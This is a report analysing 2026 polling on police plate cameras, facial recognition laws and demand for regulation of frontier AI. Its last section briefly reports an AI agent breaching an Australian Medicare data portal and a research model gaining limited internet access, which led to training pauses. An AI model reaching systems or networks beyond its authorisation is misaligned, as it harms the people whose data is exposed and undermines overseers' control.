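The largest recent scandal about police surveillance in the United States concerns cameras that read number plates, not faces. They photograph the plate of every passing vehicle, and their software can reconstruct where a car has been over days or weeks (Seets 2026, *What We Know*), but they do not identify the driver. Flock Safety, the leading supplier, has more than 100,000 cameras in the country.

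On 2 August 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that police officers had used the network to spy on their former partners. Later that month, a local news outlet reported that police had used the cameras in 2025 to search for a Texas woman who had had an abortion. *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* (Rankin, 2026) reports that by early September, candidates from both parties were attacking the cameras and Florida had ordered their removal from land beside state highways. Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin, had said in April that he didn't know what the cameras were, but he later promised to pause state funding for them.

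Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026), a survey by a progressive polling project, found that 61% of voters had heard about the cameras and 62% were concerned. Only 48% had heard about the coming cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. About 53% opposed police use of the cameras and 30% supported it, based on the reported 23-point gap and the 17% who were unsure.

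YouGov's survey of 20,000 people for the *Washington Post* was closer, with 46% opposed and 38% in favour. In August, 55% of Rhode Island voters opposed the cameras in their community, according to Emerson College Polling's *61% Think State Headed in Wrong Direction*. The National Policing Institute found similar opposition nationally, but CivicScience found more support than opposition. The last column of this table leaves out people who took neither side, which makes the polls easier to compare.

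| Poll (all 2026) | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivicScience, US adults | 43% | 36% | 54% |
| YouGov for the *Washington Post* | 38% | 46% | 45% |
| National Policing Institute, US adults | 35% | 54% | 39% |
| Navigator Research, registered voters | 30% | 53% | 36% |
| Emerson College Polling, Rhode Island voters | 31% | 55% | 36% |

The highest and lowest results are 18 points apart, and differences in wording alone could explain that. For example, Emerson and the Institute asked about cameras in people's own community, which probably lowered support.

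In the spring, before the stalking reports, a poll by the camera maker Hanwha found 77.9% support, but that included people who insisted on strict oversight. Without them, support was about 43%, the same as in CivicScience's poll, so the gap between the two polls' totals is not good evidence of a collapse in support.

The spring is also an imperfect baseline. Spokane County in Washington state had switched off nearly 100 cameras in April because of a new privacy law, and lawmakers in at least 16 states had already introduced bills on the subject, according to Winona Radio. The share of Americans who told CivicScience they were very concerned about consumer privacy had also risen, from 44% in 2022 to 51% in 2026. The best evidence of a change is that YouGov's result reportedly reverses the balance of a year before, and an 8-point lead among 20,000 respondents is too large to be sampling error.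 But that comparison spans a year, so the change may have begun well before August.

The stalking reports may have mattered mainly because they drew attention to the cameras. When Navigator asked people to choose their top three worries from a list of eight, a third chose the collection of information about innocent people and a third chose the lack of consent. Only about a quarter chose stalking, and women (24%) were no more likely than men (23%) to choose it. Women were also less concerned about the cameras overall (56%, compared with 67% of men). People seem to have learned from the scandal that the cameras record everyone, and to have disliked that more than the misuse.

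After the scandal, public acceptance of the cameras still depended heavily on their purpose. In the National Policing Institute's survey, 88.3% accepted using them to find missing or abducted children, and 17.7% accepted using them to monitor protests. Opposition was 67.6% among people aged 25 to 34 and 40.6% among those aged 65 and over. About one in nine respondents said they had changed their driving or avoided a trip in the previous year because they were worried about the cameras.

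It is too early to say how long the effect will last. In late October, New Jersey residents were split on the cameras, and 66% wanted all the data deleted after six months, according to News 12 New Jersey's *Drivers in Wayne in on Rutgers-Eagleton Poll* (2026). In November, voters in a couple of places rejected such technology, according to *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box* (Lipton, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns against the technology. Places that hold such votes probably already had strong opposition.

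No poll has shown whether the scandal affected opinion on facial recognition. People who dislike cameras that track cars might well dislike cameras that track faces even more, but the latest result from a repeated American poll question dates from August 2025.

### What a sound test needs

To test an incident's effect on opinion reliably, researchers need to ask the same question shortly before it and again afterwards, and compare the results with those for people or topics that the incident didn't affect. Without that comparison, they can't separate the incident's effect from that of everything else that happened at the time.

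The Harris polls allow one such test of a leak. In June 2006, the press revealed that the American government had been secretly searching international banking records. Harris had asked about monitoring bank and credit card transactions that February and asked again in July. Support fell by 5 points, from 66% to 61%. Over the same months, support for street cameras rose by 3 points and support for monitoring chat rooms by 2, an average of 2.5. The estimated effect of the leak is the change in the affected item minus the change in the others:

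−5 − 2.5 = −7.5 points

This calculation leaves out phone monitoring, which was also the subject of a leak, in May 2006. Support for phone monitoring rose by 8 points. Opinion therefore moved in opposite directions after the two leaks that year, and generalizing from either one alone would be misleading.

The apparent effect of an incident also depends on when the earlier poll was taken. Opposition to phone and email monitoring had grown by 13 points since 2006 in the poll taken after the Boston bombing, weeks before Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency began in June 2013. Someone comparing only polls from 2006 and late 2013 could have wrongly attributed that growth to the leaks.

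| Incident | Reading shortly before? | Same question after? | Comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 attacks (Harris) | No | Yes | No |
| London bombings, American opinion (Harris) | Yes, a month | Yes | Partly: other powers |
| London bombings, British opinion | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first: people interviewed earlier |
| London Bridge attacks | Yes, up to three days | Yes | Yes: matched users from before |
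| Banking leak, 2006 (Harris) | Yes, four months | Yes | Yes: other powers |
| Boston bombing, 2013 | No, seven to nine years | Yes | Partly: other powers |
| Border agency's data breach, 2019 (Morning Consult) | Yes, ten months | Yes | Partly: police use |
| Clearview AI, George Floyd and the wrongful arrests, 2020 | No | No | No |
| Plate-camera misuse, 2026 | A year at best | Unclear | No |

The London Bridge studies come closest to a controlled experiment. For facial recognition itself, the closest test is the 2019 breach, when general support fell by 7 points while approval of police use hardly changed. But the two polls were ten months apart, and San Francisco passed its ban between them.

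Even interrupted surveys can mislead, because the people interviewed before and after the event may not be alike. *Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (2019) advises researchers to check this and the method's other assumptions. Stecher (2026), in *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?*, studied a survey that was under way in Kenya when gunmen attacked Garissa University College in 2015. If interviewers finish one region before starting the next, the groups before and after an attack come from different places, and a difference between regions can look like an effect of the attack.

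Sample size is another obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in support, a researcher needs to interview about 1,600 people before the event and another 1,600 after it. At 40 interviews a day, each set would take 40 days, and there would have been other news by then. The Metropolitan Police's survey of Londoners, which interviews roughly 370 people a week, would also have needed over four weeks of interviews on each side of the BBC's Charing Cross programme to detect a 5-point change in support for facial recognition.

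## Do people want bans or rules, and did that become law?

In June 2026 YouGov asked 1,003 American adult citizens about four possible laws, one of which would ban law enforcement agencies from using facial recognition. 43% supported the ban, 35% opposed it and 22% were unsure. The three milder proposals each got nearly twice as much support.

| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Democrats in support | Independents | Republicans |
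|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness about when and how the government uses AI in decisions | 81% | 7% | 82% | 80% | 81% |
| Online platforms must tell users when agencies request their data | 79% | 9% | 81% | 77% | 79% |
| A "digital privacy bill of rights" | 77% | 7% | 82% | 75% | 74% |
| Ban on police use of facial recognition | 43% | 35% | 53% | 46% | 31% |

Only the ban divides the parties. Its party gap of −22 points is much closer to the 26-point gap Pew found in 2021 over federal standards for police use than to the 5-point gap over whether police use was a good idea. Republicans also support some rules less strongly than Democrats do. For example, 69% of Democrats strongly favoured telling users about data requests, compared with 40% of Republicans.

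Support for the ban was 55% among people aged 30 to 44 and 31% among those aged 65 and over. Half of men supported it, and 37% of women did. Opposition was similar among women (36%) and men (34%), but 27% of women were unsure, compared with 16% of men.

YouGov had asked 1,131 people the same question a year earlier. The two surveys provide a more recent American trend than Morning Consult's, though on a ban rather than general support.

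| | May–June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on police use | 42% | 43% |
| Oppose it | 36% | 35% |
| Democrats in support | 45% | 53% |
| Independents in support | 46% | 46% |
| Republicans in support | 35% | 31% |
| Would give up more privacy for less crime and terrorism | 42% | 34% |

The 2025 figures come from YouGov's *Privacy and Govt. Surveillance* (2025). Americans' willingness to trade privacy for safety fell by more than the 5-point margin of error on the difference, but support for the ban stayed about the same. The party gap grew from 10 points to 22, which looks like a reaction to a Republican government's use of surveillance. That 12-point increase could still be chance, because its margin of error is about 10 points before weighting and nearer 14 after. Both surveys came before the August 2026 reports of police misusing license plate cameras, so they can't show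 whether the scandal increased support for a ban.

### Accepting police use and backing a ban

YouGov also asked whether the government may use facial recognition to monitor a citizen in public. Nine percent said this was always acceptable, 52% accepted it only when the person was under investigation for a crime, 26% said it was never acceptable, and 13% weren't sure.

At least 4% of the public accepted such monitoring in some circumstances but still wanted to ban police use. The ban had 43% support, so even if everybody who said "never" supported it, another 17% of the public must have done so without ruling out such monitoring. At most 13 of those 17 points can be people who were unsure about monitoring, which leaves at least 4. The true share is probably a good deal higher, since some of the people who said "never" will have opposed the ban or had no view on it.

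These people's views may be consistent. Someone who accepts face scanning only for suspects has set a condition that live facial recognition can't meet, because the cameras process everyone who walks past. In the same survey, 32% believed the government was already monitoring their own face in public, and another 25% believed it was monitoring other people's. Someone who thinks the government is ignoring their condition might well prefer that nobody use the technology.

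The questions also cover different users. One is about "the U.S. government", which includes immigration agents and intelligence agencies, and the other is about "law enforcement agencies". Half of those who supported the ban supported it only "somewhat", and some of them may have been expressing unease in the only way the question allowed.

### Why rules beat bans

The 38-point gap between support for openness about AI and support for a ban on police facial recognition overstates the appeal of rules, because the two proposals are about different things. NetChoice's poll is a better comparison because it put the options side by side. In that poll, 65% chose new rules and only 13% chose a ban. NetChoice is a trade association with an interest in that result, but the 13% suggests that many of the 43% who backed a ban in YouGov's poll would accept something less if a pollster offered it.

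Both supporters and opponents of police use can favor rules. Supporters may expect rules to make the technology work better or last longer, while opponents may see them as the most they can get. A ban appeals only to opponents, and it would mean giving up the searches for murderers and missing children that almost everyone accepts. "Rules" is also vague enough for each respondent to imagine their own, so two people who both want openness about AI could disagree about what the government should publish. No question in YouGov's list mentioned a drawback, and the Center for Data Innovation's conditions on public safety show that even one stated drawback lowers support for limits.

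British evidence is similar. King (2022), in *Regulating facial recognition and other biometric technologies*, describes how the Ada Lovelace Institute followed its 2019 survey with a Citizens' Biometrics Council, in which 50 members of the public heard from experts and discussed what they heard. The council concluded that the country needed a strong legal framework. The Institute went further, calling for an immediate moratorium on live facial recognition in public places until Parliament passed a comprehensive law. In its survey, a majority had supported only a weaker measure, government limits on police use. Forty-six percent of respondents, and 56% of those from minority ethnic groups, supported a right to opt out.

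A moratorium of that kind falls between a ban and a rule. In Liberty's 2026 poll, more than four in ten Britons wanted the police to wait for a law. About the same share of Americans back an outright ban, although the countries and questions differ.

### American bans and some retreats

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Oakland in California and Somerville in Massachusetts soon followed. MIT Technology Review noted at the time that the bans seemed at odds with Pew's finding that 56% of Americans trusted the police with the technology. But elected councillors, not voters, passed all three bans, and national polls are weak evidence of what residents of three liberal cities think. Civil liberties groups led by the American Civil Liberties Union had campaigned for San Francisco's ban, and a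 sympathetic member of the city's board sponsored it.

San Francisco's ban did not cover shops or federal agencies, and it didn't entirely stop the police from using facial recognition. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that the city's officers had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In March that year, the city's voters passed Proposition E, which made it easier for the police to adopt new surveillance tools in general.

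In November 2020, voters in Portland, Maine, strengthened the ban on official use of facial recognition that their city council had passed in August. The new version gave people a right to sue if the city broke it. (In Portland, Oregon, the council restricted use by private businesses as well as by the city in 2020.) The Maine vote is the best example of public opinion directly becoming law, but it is an imperfect measure of opinion on facial recognition. The same left-wing campaign had put rent control and a higher minimum wage on the ballot, which also passed, and some voters will have approved the whole list.

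Maine's legislature then passed a statewide law in 2021 that more closely matches the answers people give pollsters. The law bans most government use of facial recognition but lets police request a search when they have good evidence that the person in the picture committed a serious crime.

Other places moved the same way from the opposite direction, by loosening a ban.

- New Orleans banned police use in December 2020. In July 2022 the council let officers request searches again for violent crimes.
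- Virginia barred local police in 2021 from using facial recognition without the legislature's permission. A year later the legislature gave it, on condition that the software was at least 98% accurate in federal tests.
- Vermont imposed a moratorium on police use in 2020 and made an exception the next year for investigations of child sexual exploitation.

The exceptions in New Orleans and Vermont cover the kind of crime for which polls find the most support for facial recognition, which is consistent with public opinion having led lawmakers to loosen the bans. But violent crime had risen sharply in many American cities and police were lobbying for the tool, so opinion about facial recognition itself may have had little influence. A virtual ban like Virginia's was also easy to undo, because the law already allowed lawmakers to vote for exceptions.

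Congress has passed no general law on police use of facial recognition. In 2019 lawmakers were planning a federal ban on police use, and Bernie Sanders, then running for president, had also called for one. Seven years later the House bill, limited to federal agencies, still had no Republican sponsor. One reason may be that 53% of Republican voters oppose a ban and 31% support one, according to YouGov. That opposition does less to explain the failure of the airport bill, which had three Republican sponsors and would have limited face scans rather than banned them. Airline lobbying and one committee chairman seem to have mattered more in that case than voters' views.

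### Europe's ban with exceptions

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines a ban with exceptions, an option that few polls offer. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. Each country has to pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and a judge or an independent authority normally has to approve each use beforehand. In an urgent case the police can start first, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours and stop if it is refused. Liberty wants Britain to copy this rule.

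Campaigners disagree about how much protection this gives. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, warns Britain in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* against using the Act as a model, because the Act's safeguards are "at best vague and at worst circumventable". Liberty's response to the same consultation recommends a model inspired by the Act. Both groups want tighter limits than Britain has, but they disagree about drafting and enforcement, which polls can't settle.

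Public demand seems to have played a small part in the EU's AI Act. Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of campaign groups, sought a million signatures for an EU-wide ban on biometric mass surveillance and collected fewer than 100,000. It did supply arguments and wording to members of the European Parliament who were already writing the Act. The Parliament voted in 2023 for a complete ban on live use, but national governments, which wanted exceptions for their police, got them restored in that year's negotiations.

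The result is fairly close to what the 52% in YouGov's survey said they wanted, which was monitoring only in connection with an investigation. But those respondents were American, and the nearest EU figure is the 38% of Germans who accepted government use in general.

### Britain's long wait for a law

Britain has the fullest record of both public opinion and law-making on facial recognition. In 2019 a majority wanted the government to limit police use of it. The *Home Office's Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics (2025)* ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The government promised to respond within 12 weeks but took 38 weeks.

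The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November, commits the government to a statute with specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies. A new independent body would replace several existing overseers and enforce the rules. In extreme cases, it could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology, according to the Home Office's press release, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Forces could scan only where they believed wanted people might be present, and independent testers would have to check the software for bias. Shops and other businesses would get a separate code.

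The plan does not ban or pause facial recognition, and its rules are partly meant to allow more use of it. The same press release mentions £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans, and the Home Office's *Options assessment*, which accompanied the consultation, lists faster adoption of AI among the aims of the new law. That explains why police officers and the technology industry's trade body, techUK, welcomed the plan alongside the official watchdog.

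The government says its consultation showed public support for a specific law, but the consultation is weak evidence of that. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, which the Home Office itself did not treat as representative of the public. The government's response also draws on the Home Office's 2025 survey, but the published findings leave out whether people want a law. Judging by the 2019 survey and later polls, the government is still probably right about public opinion.

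The law doesn't exist yet. The *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) shows that on 17 November William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was still waiting for the government to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. Webster welcomed the plan but asked how it would define necessary and proportionate use, how the code for businesses would be enforced, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. A week later MPs opened an inquiry into police technology, including live facial recognition, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026). Whether the rules satisfy the people who told pollsters they wanted limits will depend on the answers to Webster's questions.

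### Court, campaign, ballot or headlines

Courts have restricted police use of facial recognition less than one might expect. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Police forces rewrote their policies, but Parliament passed no law. In the second big challenge, Shaun Thompson, a youth worker whom officers had stopped after a false match, and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch argued that the Metropolitan Police's policy was unlawful. The judges had to decide whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights (Page, *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*). On 21 April 2026 they ruled that it was, although the claimants planned to appeal (Starkey, 2026, *High Court challenge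 to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*). The government promised a law about six months later, although the court had found the existing policy lawful.

Organised groups were involved on both sides in almost every case. Campaigners drafted or promoted the American city bans, brought both British court cases, and kept pressing the Home Office, for example with a joint letter in June 2026 that set out the minimum protections they wanted (Computer Weekly, *Civil society*, 2026). Police forces pushed for the exceptions in American cities, and airlines helped to stop the airport bill. Groups get more of what they want when the public already leans their way. British campaigners got a promise of legislation, which most people favour, but not the halt to police use that many of them had asked for.

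Public attention seems to have the most effect on when governments act. Portland's vote came five months after the protests over George Floyd's death, when American cities were arguing about the police in general. In 2026 the plate-camera scandal led to Florida's removal order within about a month, with elections two months away. In Britain, as far as polls show, people were about as favourable to limits on facial recognition in 2019 as they are now, but the issue never got that kind of attention. This explanation is a guess from the sequence of events, because pollsters rarely ask where facial recognition ranks among the issues that decide people's votes.

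The cases also overstate opinion's influence, because they are all places where something happened. In YouGov's survey, 53% of Democrats supported a ban and 25% opposed it, so a ban would probably win a vote in most heavily Democratic American cities. But only a couple of dozen cities and counties, out of many thousands, have passed one. San Francisco residents probably hold similar views on police cameras to residents of Seattle or Chicago, but San Francisco had a campaign with a draft ordinance and a politician willing to put it to a vote.

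## How much regulation of frontier AI does the public want?

Most Americans want more regulation of AI than they have now. At least ten polls asked about AI between September and early November 2026, and large majorities supported safety standards or a new regulator in the polls that offered those options. Support for stopping development is much less clear, ranging from 21% to more than two-thirds.

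By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. The AI policy newsletter Transformer describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to go further by banning "superintelligent" AI and halting advanced development until a new federal body has set rules, according to the left-leaning news site Common Dreams.

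The polls below are all American. Opinion in Britain, the EU and China could easily differ, as it does on facial recognition.

### Standards, pauses and bans

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) reports that 86% of American adults supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

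That 30% is low compared with other polls on pausing AI. Support for a pause or a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered, as *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows. It reports a June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules. The survey asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between two approaches at a time, with a counterargument to regulation included.

| Choice | Result | Not sure |
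|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | Standards, 66% to 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | Ban, 63% to 17% | 20% |

In this survey, 63% of voters chose a ban over having no rules, a 46-point lead, but 21% chose a ban over standards, which led by 45 points. If everyone answered both questions, at least 42% chose a ban over no rules but did not choose it over standards. A politician could cite either 63% or 21% as the level of support for a ban.

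Respondents saw only two options at a time, so standards had no advantage from being the middle option. But "no regulation" is an easy option to beat, and "standards" is as vague a word as "rules".

Other surveys have found about as much support for a pause as the Institute found for a ban over having no rules. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), an autumn survey of 2,000 adults, nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds wanted a pause. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned the survey. The progressive pollster Data for Progress found that more than two-thirds of over 1,300 likely voters agreed with the Sanders and Casar proposal. Its question combined a pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so anyone who wanted only one of them had to accept or reject both.

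A slowdown is easier to support. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down, according to *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a round-up by Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation. Asking people whether they agree with a statement usually raises the figure. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly summarised its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

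None of these questions was about whether a company should need approval before releasing a model, which is the main feature of the MONITOR Act. A 2025 Gallup survey came closer, finding majorities for government regulation of AI and for testing by independent experts. Gallup ran it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American leadership in technology and so had no obvious reason to want that result.

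### Does safety still win if America might fall behind?

The best recent figure on the speed of AI development comes from the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-September that half of voters in another poll thought AI was moving too fast. Differences in wording alone could explain the 14-point gap.

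Respondents to the AP-NORC poll also rated the importance of several goals for the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. But people rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

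Four other polls did ask people to choose. Fox News surveyed 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, and Change Research, which works for Democratic campaigns, surveyed 1,741 in February 2026 for its *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026). *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a poll that the news site Politico published in September.

| Poll | The cost or the alternative | Result |
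|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China | About eight in ten chose a careful approach |
| Change Research, February 2026 | Possibly losing America's lead in AI | Voters preferred rules |
| Goddard (Politico), September 2026 | Slowing down and perhaps falling behind | Split |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slower AI development | 86% for standards, 9% against |

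The Politico result differs from the other three. Its respondents were hardly complacent, since 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. One possible explanation is that the other polls asked about rules or care, which people can imagine having without losing much, while Politico asked directly about slowing down. Another is timing. By September, President Trump was arguing that a slowdown would give China an advantage, and his voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead. Both explanations could be true, and separating them would require repeating a question first asked before September.

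Safety appears far more popular than innovation when questions don't mention China. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September that names no sponsor, asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Of those polled, 76% chose safety and 12% chose innovation.

### Who do people trust to make the rules?

Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, and most doubt that it will do so effectively. In a probability-based University of Pennsylvania survey in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 67% of the 5,119 adults Pew Research Center surveyed that February had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If both figures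 are accurate for the whole public, at least 32% of Americans hold both views.

Public confidence in companies is no higher. In the Pew survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Quinnipiac found more distrust in September, when 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. The 15-point gap is poor evidence that trust fell sharply between the surveys, because Quinnipiac asked about leaders, and people may trust a company's leaders less than the company itself.

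People also have a low opinion of AI companies' motives, though they see some good ones. In a CBS News (2026) poll in May, 78% of adults said AI companies are trying to encourage AI's use to give the companies more power, 78% said to replace human workers, and 71% said to make scientific and medical advances. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that a University of Southern California survey published the day before the November elections found distrust of large technology companies in both parties.

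In October, Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

- Independent experts outside the government and the industry: 48%
- A new federal agency, similar to the one that regulates food and drugs: 33%
- AI companies: 21%
- An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations: 21%
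- None of those listed: 17%

Support for a new agency is much higher when a poll offers no alternatives. A few weeks earlier, 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026). The word "bipartisan" probably helped, because it implies that the other party won't be in charge. Many people haven't considered which level of government should lead. In the Annenberg survey, 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states, but 33% weren't sure, compared with 1% who weren't sure whether the government had done too little.

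### Which party wants more regulation?

Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans want more regulation than there is now. Democrats want more than Republicans do, so the party gap is negative on every general question below. The row on serious risks comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| View | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
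|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks are very serious (YouGov, September 2026) | 29% | 53% | −24 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026) | 58% | 80% | −22 |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow, September 2026) | 54% | 76% | −22 |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research, October 2026) | 61% | 74% | −13 |
| Put safety before innovation (*Trump and AI*, September 2026) | 73% | 80% | −7 |

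The partisan gap is smallest in the last row, where the question did not mention the government or a law. It is about three times as large when people judge what the government has done. Some Republicans who care about safety may not want to criticise a Republican administration, or may think regulation is the wrong way to achieve safety.

Many Republican voters also think Trump disagrees with them about whether to put AI safety or innovation first. In *Trump and AI*, 42% of Republicans thought Trump put innovation first and 28% thought he put safety first. Since 73% put safety first themselves, at least 15% of Republicans both preferred safety and thought Trump put innovation first.

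Confidence in the government has reversed with the presidency. Pew asked about it in 2024, under Joe Biden, and again in February 2026.

| Little or no confidence in... | 2024: Republicans | 2024: Democrats | 2026: Republicans | 2026: Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 59% | 53% | 65% |

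Democrats were 16 points less likely than Republicans to doubt the government in 2024 and 13 points more likely in 2026. Of that 29-point swing, 20 points came from Democrats. The partisan gap on the question about companies shifted 13 points in the same direction, even though control of the companies, unlike control of the government, had not changed. Democrats may now associate AI firms with the administration, which has opposed slowing them down.

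Confidence in the government is a bad proxy for demand for regulation. Most Democrats who have lost confidence in federal regulators still want strict rules. In 2026, Democrats wanted more regulation than Republicans despite having less confidence in the government.

The parties disagree more about working with other countries. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans wanted to develop AI with a large group of allies, although only 19% of Republicans wanted to work alone. The split looks deeper when a question offers only two answers. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, in which 51% wanted America to coordinate with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose acting independently.

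The partisan division almost vanished in a survey where people read the arguments first. In summer 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation showed 1,202 adults briefings with the strongest case for and against each proposal, which experts from both sides had checked. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats then supported the US working towards an international AI treaty. The sample came from opt-in panels, and supporting one particular treaty is easier than choosing coordination in general, so the briefings may not be the only reason the division was smaller.

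### Did the incidents of 2026 change opinion?

In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI was pausing some of its training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

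A few pollsters asked the same question more than once around that time. The last row, from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), covers the year before.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI among the top five priorities for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 7%, December 2025 | 21%, October 2026 | +14 |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 | +6 |
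| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | About the same, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | Little |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65%, February–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 | +3 |
| Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 | +5 |

The Annenberg survey is the most careful of these because 1,241 of its roughly 1,300 respondents took part both times. The share saying "too little" rose 2.5 points between the two full samples (95% range −2.1 to +7.2) and 3.4 points among the people who took part both times (−0.3 to +7.1). The second range is narrower but still just includes zero.

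The survey could pick up a large change, since opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months. But interviewing ended on 19 July, before the news of the pauses or the Australian breach, so the results are better evidence of opinion before the incidents than of the incidents' effect.

Navigator asked its question on regulation both before and after the summer's news, but the last row of the table suggests that the 6-point rise wasn't a reaction to that news. Demand for regulation rose by 5 points in Quinnipiac's polls in the 11 months to March 2026, and by 6 points in Navigator's in the ten months to October. It seems to have been growing about as fast before the summer's news as during it, although the pollsters asked different questions. Part of Quinnipiac's rise comes from fewer people having no view. Among those who took a side, the share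 saying the government wasn't doing enough went from 82% to 85%.

Opinion on the pace of AI also appears to have changed little. In February, Pew found that 63% of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC found 64% in late September, in the middle of OpenAI's second pause. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, and AP-NORC doesn't seem to have offered one. The results therefore aren't exactly comparable, but a big shift towards alarm should still have shown up.

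Some polls do suggest that Americans have become more worried about AI. YouGov's headline in September was that concerns about AI were rising quickly. Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University found that attitudes to AI became less positive in 2026 after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. This may not have made Americans much more likely to want regulation, perhaps because about two-thirds wanted it already.

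AI clearly became a higher priority for the public. In Navigator's polls, the share who put it among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, then to 16% in September and 21% in early October. The 10-point rise after August took two months. With samples of about 1,000, which is usual for such polls, its margin of error would be about 3 points. No other issue Navigator tested rose as much during the year.

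The timing fits the incidents, but it also fits the last weeks of an election campaign in which data centres had become an issue in major races. Some of the new 21% may be thinking of electricity bills or jobs rather than an agent breaking into a government website. When Navigator asked people for their top two concerns about AI, 44% picked safety and security, a category ranging from scams to AI threatening humanity, and 35% picked the economy. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents doing so on their own.

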